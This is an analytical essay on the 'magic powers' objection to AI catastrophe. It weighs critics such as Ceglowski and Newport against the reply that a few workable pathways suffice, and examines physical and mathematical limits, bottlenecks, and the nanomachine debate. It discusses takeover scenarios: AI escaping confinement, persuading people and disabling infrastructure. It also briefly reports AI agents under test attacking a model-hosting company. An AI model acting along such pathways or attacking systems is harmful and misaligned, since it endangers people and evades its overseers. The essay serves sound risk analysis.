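# The "magic powers" objection to AI catastrophe, and the reply that a few workable pathways are enough

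## What the objection claims and what the reply claims

The "magic powers" objection is a criticism of the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. People who hold that view often describe a machine that becomes far more intelligent than its makers, then designs new weapons, talks its way out of confinement or breaks into every computer within reach. Critics answer that no real system could do such things, and that these scenarios give the machine magic powers. Those who make the usual reply grant that most of the scenarios are impossible, but hold that the few possible ones could still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

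A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) uses a similar definition but counts only tasks where it is reasonably clear what "better" means and people are not already close to the best possible performance. These conditions exclude tic-tac-toe and make poetry a borderline case.

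*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay by the software blogger Internet of Bugs, complains that the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, conflates two definitions of superintelligence. The lower standard is a machine that beats every human at almost every mental task, and the much higher one is a machine smarter than humanity collectively. Chess programs beat every human player, but it took humanity collectively to conceive of and build the first one. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because a machine that meets only the lower standard needs much less "magic".

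A catastrophe means harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses mass death and extinction together because the first could lead to the second through war, broken infrastructure or ecological collapse. A pathway is a specific sequence of steps by which an AI system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. This includes both a doomsday cult asking an obedient AI system to design a virus and an AI system acting against its makers.

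### The objection in its makers' words

The web developer Maciej Ceglowski made the objection at length in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that machines smarter than people are a cause for worry. Ceglowski began with six premises he thought Bostrom's case depends on: that thinking minds exist, that brains run on ordinary physics, that minds far smarter than ours are possible, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, that a machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would try to improve itself whatever its goals were. On his account, these premises lead to a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly and then persuades people to hand it factories, custom DNA or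 an internet connection.

Ceglowski compared this machine to an all-powerful genie that follows orders so literally that the result is disastrous. In his parody, researchers build a joke-telling robot, leave it to improve itself over a weekend, and return to find it so funny that humanity laughs itself to extinction. Later in the talk, he called the whole belief a religion because the imagined AI has "all the attributes of God: it's omnipotent, omniscient".

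He did use the word "magic" about a related idea, saying that anyone who thinks we live inside a computer simulation believes in magic. The phrase "magic powers" is hard to trace to a first author. In a 2021 comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader wrote that a machine that starts out locked in a lab would need "literal mental superpowers" to conquer the world. Another thought AI gods were less plausible than traditional gods, which are supernatural and could at least exist undetectably, while the laws of physics rule out a god made of hardware. A third reader used the phrase "magic powers", but to describe the gods of mythology.

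In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed the arguments against worrying and listed more than thirty dismissive labels, among them "magical thinking", "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Nine of the labels come from Ceglowski's talk, but not all of them match what he said. Yampolskiy has critics calling safety researchers "alchemists", for example, whereas Ceglowski said that everyone's understanding of the mind, his own included, is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, and he spoke of the alchemists with some respect. Yampolskiy is a party to the dispute (he compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change), and his list is better evidence of how heated the exchange has become than of what critics argue. His classification of the objections is more useful, with six groups covering priorities, technical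 matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and a miscellaneous remainder. He doesn't list "magic" as a separate objection, probably because people use the word for several of the listed objections at once.

The objection has changed little since. Mind Matters' *AGI as Magic* (2024) made it in the headline and added "Not Real, But Still Deadly". Internet of Bugs, writing after the Yudkowsky and Soares book, concluded that the superintelligence of the scary scenarios "is not bound by science or the laws of the universe". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, raised the objection again in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether anyone could. He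 thought talk of self-improving AI lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

### Four claims behind one word

These critics use "magic" in different senses. It can mean that an ability would break a law of nature, that intelligence alone could not deliver it, that nobody has explained how it would work, or that the story resembles fiction or religion. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

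To show that an ability breaks a law of nature, a critic needs a law of physics or a mathematical proof that rules it out at any level of intelligence. The critic also needs to show that the scenario requires that ability. Internet of Bugs makes the most serious attempt, using chaos theory, the study of systems in which differences too small to measure grow into large ones. Chaos is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead. The blogger argues that humanity is a more complicated system than the weather, so no machine could foresee how people would respond to an attack, then to its next move, and so on. The blogger concludes that a superintelligence certain to succeed would have to transcend mathematics.

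The limit on prediction is real, and a critic can use it to refute the claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares do make, that a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone *would* succeed. But it could still succeed, since generals win wars without forecasting every decision the enemy will take. A reader commenting on Newport's essay leaves a similar gap. The reader argues that superintelligent machines are impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem (in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved). That argument is aimed at a machine that never errs and can settle every logical question. The reader allows that a machine that merely made fewer mistakes than people could outperform them in most economically valuable work, and such a machine is already close to the one Nielsen defines. Ceglowski did not rest his case on physics.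 In setting out Bostrom's premises, he said that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that how far above us the limit lies is an open empirical question.

His own arguments mostly support the claim that intelligence alone could not provide the ability. He said that Stephen Hawking could not persuade a cat to enter a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein, who had the use of his arms, would have had to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence. Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. He also argued that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation and its tools.

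It would help to have a record of cases in which a large advantage in intelligence failed to produce power, with an account of what was missing each time. Ceglowski's examples are a start, though he selected them himself. Nielsen offers evidence on the other side, noting that people have used superior intelligence to wipe out many species, often without malice, because it was convenient. The desert island is the best of Ceglowski's examples because it makes clear what is missing. It also shows that the argument depends on the machine being cut off from the factories, laboratories and people that make intelligence productive. In 2016 he could describe an AI as "sitting on a server somewhere", having to talk to people to achieve its goals. That description is now out of date. Newport himself describes how, in the summer of 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face,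 a company that hosts AI models, and he blames OpenAI for adding dangerous features and removing restrictions.

The complaint that ordinary readers make most naturally is that nobody has given a mechanism. In another comment under Newport's essay, a reader objects that news stories never explain *how* AI, which has no physical presence, is going to kill us. Someone replies that it could shut down electricity, water, gas and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, reports hearing an AI investor make much the same complaint about "the doomers". A critic could support the charge by showing that the crucial step is missing from each published scenario. The case would be much stronger if capable people had tried hard to supply that step and failed.

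Some details are left out deliberately, however. Nielsen notes that detailed instructions would be the most direct argument for the danger, but that publishing them would create it. For this reason, he cut a section on specific pandemic agents from the printed version of a 2026 talk. He remarked that critics can call such a discussion too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. This is a reasonable justification for withholding details, but their absence is not evidence that a mechanism exists.

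The last claim is that the story resembles fiction or religion. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway superintelligence a persistent trope of science fiction, familiar from images of robots running amok. The humanities scholar James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of tech "prophets" announcing a "God-like" machine, and Newport writes of companies bent on summoning "a digital God". A historian or sociologist could test this claim by looking for evidence that people took the idea from novels and films, or that believers hold on to it as members of a sect hold on to a failed prophecy. Internet of Bugs offers a little evidence of the second kind, pointing out that the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario have since moved their dates back. But forecasters should also move their dates when the evidence changes, so the example would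 need more support.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Even if a critic proved that everyone who fears superintelligence got the fear from films, and that their community resembles a religion with prophets, an apocalypse and donations, this would not show that the fear is false. It would explain how people came to believe in the danger, but what a machine could do depends on the machine and the world.

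Ceglowski himself gives the best example of true claims that sound like magic. He imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who practised alchemy. Newton would look up the philosopher's stone, the legendary means of turning base metals into gold, and find that we have it, although the gold comes out radioactive. He would also read about invisible rays that kill, and about a new metal, two handfuls of which can blow up a city. Ceglowski says modern physics "would sound like pure mysticism" to an alchemist, even though all of these claims are true. He tells the story to show how little we understand about minds, but it is an equally good argument against rejecting a claim because it sounds mystical.

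Critics have a good answer, which Ceglowski gives in the same talk. He imagines people in robes coming to the door to explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, the householder can find no fault in their arguments. He should still not join them, because the robes, the remote compound and the chanting in unison are signs of a cult, and cults have a poor record. Ceglowski calls this reasoning the outside view, while the inside view judges the arguments on their merits. He also borrows a point from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that one crank history after another convinced him, even though they contradicted each other. A person who knows that clever arguments win him over too easily has reason to discount them.

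This argument is sound, but it only sets a starting probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one apocalyptic prophecy in a thousand comes true, and that the evidence for this one is a hundred times likelier if the prophecy is true than if it is false. The evidence raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. The same evidence would bring someone who began at even odds to 99%, so the belief's origin makes a large difference. But a critic who cites only that origin has given a reason to demand strong evidence without yet examining any.

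The starting probability is also open to argument, because it depends on which group a belief belongs to. It is tiny if superintelligence is grouped with UFO cults, and a good deal higher if it is grouped with warnings that technical experts have given about their own work. Yampolskiy observes that many people who dismiss the danger have careers and stock options that depend on AI development going ahead, which is as good a reason to discount their confidence as the robes are to discount the visitors'. Nielsen, who fears superintelligence, writes in his 2025 essay that it is usually a good idea to ignore wild-sounding scenarios, but that sometimes the world really does change.

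### The reply as an argument

The usual reply answers critics who say that the abilities are impossible. It doesn't address where the belief came from.

1. Many of the pathways that people have proposed are impossible, and perhaps most pathways are.
2. "Most pathways are impossible" does not entail "all pathways are impossible".
3. So the impossibility of most pathways leaves open a remainder, meaning one or more pathways that still stand when the impossible ones are gone.
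4. One workable pathway could be enough for a catastrophe.
5. So the impossibility of most pathways is not a sufficient reason to dismiss AI catastrophe.

The argument is valid. Its first line concedes the critic's point that most pathways are impossible. Its second line is a matter of logic, since one pathway may work even if most fail, just as one key on a ring may open a door that the others don't. There is also no natural way to count pathways. A writer can turn one scenario into fifty by varying the details, so the fact that most are impossible is weak evidence about the chance that something works.

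A disjunctive argument is one whose conclusion follows if any one of several pathways works. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard case in this form before criticising it. In that version, superhuman AI systems could take control of the future if at least one of several things is true, such as their having "ultra-powerful capabilities" in technology design and strategic scheming. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of if-then steps, and that a failure at any step would prevent the catastrophe. That would make the argument conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion follows only if every step succeeds. Both descriptions can be right, since each pathway is a chain of steps and the general case relies on there being many pathways.

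The reply works best against a critic who rejects pathways one at a time, like the sceptics Yampolskiy describes, who find a weakness in one pathway and conclude that there is nothing to fear. It is much weaker against a general argument. If Newport is right that superintelligence is many innovations away and may be impossible, every pathway that needs it is ruled out, or at least distant. The same holds if Ceglowski is right that intelligence never yields much power by itself. Replying that most pathways are not all pathways doesn't answer either critic, because each gives a reason that covers all the cases. Someone who wants to answer them has to show that the reason is false or has exceptions.

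### What the reply leaves unproved

Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that one argument for dismissing AI catastrophe fails. Three further claims are needed to show that the danger is worth acting on.

The reply needs at least one pathway to work, and there may be none that does. Yampolskiy writes that an infinite number of pathways lead to the release of a dangerous AI, but he is counting ways the design or use of a system could go wrong, and a long list of those doesn't show that the system could then kill hundreds of millions of people. Nielsen asks, without mentioning AI, whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily followed procedure that would cause catastrophic damage. He took this approach in 2023 because people respond to talk of "Godlike capabilities" by saying, reasonably in his view, that no AI will be able to do that, whereas the existence of a recipe is a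 question about physics and present-day technology. In 2025 he wrote that we know of no such recipe so far. By 2026 he thought it very likely that a superintelligence would find one, but he acknowledged that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions, so at this point the case rests on informed guesswork.

Someone or something must also find the workable pathway and follow it. Nielsen grants that we are probably very far from a complete understanding of nature, so a superintelligence could greatly speed up science without discovering any of the recipes. He lists four hopes left to anyone relying on good fortune: that the recipes don't exist, that superintelligent systems can't develop them, that safeguards stop people from learning them, and that nobody who learns one has both the will and the means to use it. He strongly doubts all four. Yampolskiy thinks the question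 of will is settled, because nothing could stop a person from building a dangerous AI on purpose. That may be so, but a person's intent to cause harm doesn't make an impossible step possible.

Finally, the pathway must be decisive. Nielsen's four hopes don't address this, because a recipe for ruin is ruinous by definition, but most pathways carry no such guarantee. People would notice and fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. In his 2025 essay Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response, and imagines DNA order screening, controls on laboratory equipment, and police and intelligence work stopping a cult from carrying out a virus attack. He doubts that such institutions can keep up with a superintelligence over the medium term. Newport expects the damage to stop well short of catastrophe, at what he calls "cyber mayhem". He could hold this view and still accept every line of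 the numbered argument except the fourth.

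## Separating impossible abilities from difficult ones

Critics call almost everything a superintelligence does in a catastrophe scenario impossible, and people who reply that a few workable pathways are enough often concede most of this without checking. Some of these abilities are impossible at any level of intelligence, but many others are only slow, expensive or untried. We need to separate the two groups to know how many workable pathways remain.

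An ability is impossible if a law of physics or a mathematical proof rules it out, no matter how much intelligence is applied. Limits such as experiment time, materials or missing data are bottlenecks, which slow an ability down without making it impossible.

### How to sort a claimed ability

An ability has to be stated precisely before anyone can judge whether it is impossible or only difficult. The claim that a machine could "hack anything" is too vague to check, but people can sensibly argue about whether it could break into a particular hospital's network within a month, working only over the internet. A useful statement gives the result, the accuracy, the time allowed and what the machine starts with. Small changes in wording can reverse the verdict. For example, forecasting the weather is routine for tomorrow but not for a given day next year.

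The next step is to look for a law or a proof that excludes the ability as stated, since an ability can resemble an impossible one and still be possible. It also helps to ask whether a weaker ability would be enough for the scenario. For example, a burglar can break into a house without a key that opens every lock.

If no known law or proof rules out an ability, the next step is to identify the bottlenecks and what would relieve each one. Faster computers relieve some and money relieves others, but a few only take time, as when cells have to grow. Anyone defending the scenario then has to address whether the AI could get what it needs.

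The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) points out in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that it is very hard to prove a technology won't work if it breaks no law of physics, but that this doesn't make the technology inevitable. An argument that an ability is impossible can also be mistaken, which affects estimates of the chance that some pathway works.

### What physics and mathematics exclude

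Energy can change form, but no process creates or destroys it, so every machine needs a supply of energy, however clever its designer. Nielsen calls it deeply unsatisfactory to argue further that great destruction takes so much energy that nothing small or inexpensive could cause it. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. One crystal dropped in the sea freezes the oceans. This takes no large source of energy, because the water only changes from one arrangement to another of similar energy.

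Nielsen's real example is the bacteria that evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. The bacteria got their energy from sunlight, so they didn't violate conservation of energy. That law rules out a machine that creates its own energy, but a small trigger can still release energy that is already there, as a match can in a dry forest.

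The speed of light sets another firm limit, because no signal can travel faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second. If an AI system were split between Earth and the Moon, each half would wait more than two and a half seconds for a reply from the other. Between Earth and Mars, the wait would be at least six minutes. This rules out a single mind that reacts instantly across the solar system. The limit makes little difference to scenarios set on Earth, where a signal could reach the far side of the planet and return in about an eighth of a second.

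Mathematics excludes some abilities too. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. Suppose someone had such a predictor, called H. They could use it to write another program, D, which takes the code of any program and uses H to predict what that program would do when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong and a perfect predictor can't exist.

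More intelligence doesn't help solve the halting problem, because Turing's proof makes no assumption about how the program that tries to solve it works. It follows that no program can find every flaw in every possible piece of software. But a hacker needs only one flaw in one piece of software, and programmers often prove that a particular program will stop. Defenders also can't build a checker that correctly judges every program safe or unsafe. Turing's proof covers computers as we understand them, and Nielsen thinks a superintelligence probably couldn't solve the halting problem "absent very unexpected changes".

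### Hard problems that may have no fast solution

Critics sometimes add NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find, to the list of things no machine could solve quickly. A well-known example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its length. But there are about 4 × 10^30 different round trips through 30 cities, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 140 billion years to try them all.

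But computers don't have to try every route. Cleverer methods solve a 30-city case almost instantly, and researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every case, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem (its square or cube, for example) instead of multiplying with each added city. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so it is conjectured to be impossible but not ruled out. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof either way since 2000.

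Even if the conjecture is true, it may not limit a machine much in practice. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, and standard programs usually find one within a few per cent of it. Nielsen suggests that many technical design problems are similar, at least loosely, because a good design is easy to recognise but hard to find. A superintelligence might then be unable to find the best possible weapon, but an attacker would only need one that works.

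Approximation doesn't always help. For some NP-complete problems, finding even a roughly good answer is as hard as finding the best one. In other tasks, a nearly correct answer is useless. For example, a secret key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message. An attacker who can't guess the key has to steal it or trick someone into handing it over, and the difficulty of guessing the key doesn't prevent either.

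### What chaos does and does not limit

Internet of Bugs based the most serious argument from physics on chaos, which strongly limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days. Measurements ten times better start the forecast with a tenth of the error, which grows back to its old size after about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10), or about five days. Instruments ten times better therefore extend the useful forecast by about five days, instruments a hundred times better by ten, and instruments a million times better by thirty.

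At that rate, a forecaster who wanted another year would need measurements about 10^73 times better, which is far beyond any possible instrument. In the real atmosphere, errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, so better measurements would probably extend the forecast even less. Intelligence can't make up the difference, because two atmospheres that give identical readings on every instrument will soon have different weather. A detailed forecast for a particular day next year is therefore almost certainly impossible.

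Much about a chaotic system is still predictable, though. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, nobody can predict who will catch a new virus on which day, but a very contagious virus will spread if nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. Internet of Bugs extends the argument from weather to people, but nobody has measured how fast errors grow in forecasts of human affairs. Some of those forecasts are very reliable, such as the forecast that there will be a rush hour on Monday.

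Someone who can intervene in a system also needs much less foresight than someone who can only watch it. A double pendulum, made of one rod hinged to the end of another, is a standard classroom example of chaos, but engineers can balance one upright by measuring its position many times a second and nudging the base. They only need to predict its motion as far as the next nudge. Similarly, chaos rules out a plan of attack that fixes every move months in advance, but not one that the attacker keeps revising.

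### Nielsen's three barriers

Most of the abilities in catastrophe scenarios break no law of physics, so the argument is about bottlenecks. Nielsen divides the obstacles to scientific discovery into three types.

The intellectual barrier is that some ideas may be hard to find even for a superintelligence. It could be much better than people at almost every problem and still be far from all-knowing.

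The resource barrier is that some discoveries are expensive to make. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build an enormous particle accelerator. Intelligence can reduce the money needed, as it did when physicists designed better detectors. It may also help someone raise the money faster, for instance by running a hedge fund to pay for the next accelerator, an idea that amuses Nielsen.

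The experimental barrier is that some facts have to be observed. Nielsen argues that someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would still be surprisingly bad at medicine. They might work out that a molecule like DNA is possible, but not that human bodies use it. How our bodies work depends on facts that could have turned out otherwise, such as the accidents of evolution and the environment a person grew up in. The same is true of the climate, psychology and much of astronomy. A machine designing a disease would need such facts about the immune system. But scientists have already observed and published many of them, so the machine would face this barrier only for facts that haven't been published.

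Thinking achieves the most when people already have an accurate theory. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. Its inventors found it by thinking about what people already knew about computation. But physicists have spent about twenty years studying water from first principles, and as far as Nielsen knows, they still can't derive the ordinary equations of fluid flow from quantum mechanics. He expects a superintelligence to make many deductions of this sort, though he says he can't be sure.

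It is also hard to predict how much observation a discovery needs. Nielsen once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have arrived at nuclear weapons by thought alone, because it would have needed many experiments before the idea even seemed plausible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun was enough to make very large explosions a serious possibility, since nobody then could explain what powered it. Branwen has a point that the Sun could raise the suspicion, but building a bomb also takes knowledge of neutrons and uranium, which nobody could get by looking at the Sun.

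People make two opposite errors about bottlenecks. Some mistake a bottleneck for a law of nature and conclude that no amount of intelligence, money or time could complete a difficult experiment. Others ignore bottlenecks. Nielsen says that some people who worry about AI used to hold this naive view, imagining that a superintelligence could speed up all of science by "just thinking". Both errors appear in two long-running disputes, about a falling apple and about very small machines.

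### Relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* contains a famous claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little evidence. The policy writer Dean Ball has since taken up the claim. In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see the stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit a second. After about six weeks they have some four million bits, which form a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and scientists use the time between them to work out the physics of the senders' universe. Much later, humanity tricks the slow-witted senders into building nanomachines for it.

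Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. (General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time.) He says it might guess the theory from one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from a finite amount of data. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could at best single out one possibility in about a million. But a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. An ideal reasoner who considered every theory a computer could run, and gave more weight to the simpler ones, would learn far more from a frame than a person does. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a limit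 must be close to what we are used to. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to withstand.

In a long reply, titotal concedes much of this. A machine could guess from two frames, in which the apple has turned slightly, that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. Three frames could show that it is speeding up. After that, each new frame quickly adds less, and the twenty-first contains hardly anything new. Counting bits overstates the evidence, since a very sharp camera with its lens cap on still produces many bits but records nothing useful.

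In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. titotal calculates that two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is ten times too small, because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but the corrected movement is still too small to see. In ten seconds, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, he needed a ball weighing about 160 kg, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

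Many other theories would fit the frames equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume that an unseen object some 10^25 times heavier than the apple lies out of shot. Astronomers found the evidence for relativity over Newton in a slight drift of Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight as it passes the Sun, and a webcam pointed at an apple records neither. titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, invites them to deduce relativity from the two, and then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

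Whether titotal has refuted Yudkowsky depends on what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the machine would have good reason to believe general relativity and could use it. Yudkowsky wrote only that the machine would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps a less favored one than Newton's theory. No law rules out this weaker claim. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved space before Einstein needed it, and a machine that listed simple theories of physics might well include general relativity.

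Yudkowsky's own rules count against the stronger claim. He says a bit of data can't provide information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Relativity changes the fall of an apple on Earth by at most about one part in a billion, far less than any webcam could detect. The frames are therefore almost exactly as likely under Einstein's theory as under Newton's, and seeing them should leave the odds between the two theories unchanged. If the machine favoured relativity, it would be only because the theory seemed simpler or more natural. More computing power wouldn't help the machine distinguish the theories, but telescope observations would.

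A library would fix it faster, since any real AI system can read what physicists have already found. titotal admits that no real system would be as constrained as the one in the thought experiment, which limits how much reassurance anyone can take from it. titotal concludes that "intelligence is not magic" and that no amount of intelligence can overcome the need for suitable observations and equipment. That is true of a machine that can only watch an apple. But if a machine can order equipment or pay a laboratory, the same need is a bottleneck, and calling it a fundamental limit is the first of the two errors. Yudkowsky comes close to the other error at the end of his story, where the trapped humans order proteins by post, have someone mix the vials and get working nanomachines, apparently without a failed experiment.

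### Self-replicating nanomachines

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would build objects by guiding molecules into place with atomic precision. An assembler that could build copies of itself would multiply quickly. Yudkowsky has used a version of the idea in which "diamondoid bacteria" spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike all at once. titotal discovered that Yudkowsky coined the phrase himself. Scientists have worked on a related technique, diamond mechanosynthesis, which builds diamond-like structures by pressing molecules together.

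The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his 2001 *Scientific American* article as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Smalley argued that the fingers would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms too and couldn't all fit into so small a space. They would also be too sticky, because the atom they carried would bond to them and stay attached.

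Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to each other. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers, so fingers can't be necessary. Baum (2003) introduced the full exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

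Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and used it to make a better objection. The enzymes we know work in water, he argued, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Working without water would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Tiny conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

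Smalley first argued that building with atoms would need impossible fingers, which would rule the idea out if true. By the end of the exchange, his argument depended instead on how many reactions could be made to work, which is a matter for experiment. He still treated this practical difficulty as an impossibility, telling Drexler that such an assembler "cannot be built" and taking Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed. Living cells had already shown that molecular machines can copy themselves, so the only open question was whether such machines could work dry and build things that cells can't.

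Drexler's side made the opposite error. He argued, with supporting calculations, that the right molecules would allow millions of reactions a second with the reliability of a computer. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler expected the technology around 2015, and himself guessed that it would arrive by 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, wanted to build a desktop factory that would turn gases such as propane into diamond-like products. It planned to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

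titotal's 2023 review describes what happened when people tried. One simulation tested a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Pulling the tool away took energy, which the operator could supply, but the carbon pair tended to come away with it. A tool tipped with germanium left the carbon behind in only one of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version never did. The same study found that two tools would fuse if their tips met. A later simulation found that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal doubted.

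Only one experimental group joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that ten months' work on diamond had produced only a few blurred images. Diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and a damaged microscope tip has to be moved to a metal surface for repair and then back. The group switched to silicon and had more success. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

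The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the question should be whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed that they had about a 50% chance of building something like a nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamond-like. titotal thought a diamond-like, self-copying factory had at most a 10% chance of being possible even in principle. Both were more than 90% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible. They disagreed mainly about how much the need for experiments would slow an AI down. titotal argued that an AI would either have to work at the pace of human laboratory staff or spend years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought the automated laboratory might take less than a year, given "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal asked why nobody in that nation would warn the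 rest of the world.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a nation of helpers would ease the bottleneck in experiments, but a machine that already controls a nation has most of the power that the nanomachines were supposed to give it. Both men admitted that their numbers were guesses.

Experiments since titotal's review have made part of it out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has built carbon structures two atoms at a time, on silicon instead of diamond. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope passes a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the company's version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. The molecules are also the tools used for building. Freitas and Merkle, who had done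 theoretical work on the problem for more than two decades, are among the co-authors, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the transfer works. Each tool is a small cage of atoms that holds up a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a cap. The team first removes two atoms from the silicon chip's hydrogen coating to make a reactive spot. It then knocks off the iodine, switches the voltage to zero and lowers the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon bonds to the silicon, and when the team pulls the chip back, the carbon's bond to the tool breaks.

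This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X. They also added new pairs to pairs already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Each step in building two such chains side by side succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had less control when they used the same tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many others it tore out a silicon atom. They could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five steps. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom instead of a germanium atom at the top of the cage. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

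These results count against Smalley's most general claim, because mechanical positioning in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, can produce the intended reaction nearly every time. He was right that pushing molecules together is not enough, since the bare-silicon experiments went wrong about half the time until the researchers prepared the surface or redesigned the tool. His prediction that the list of reactions would be very short also still stands, because it contains only a handful so far. titotal had suggested in 2023 that the earlier project might have achieved something useful if it had also studied silicon.

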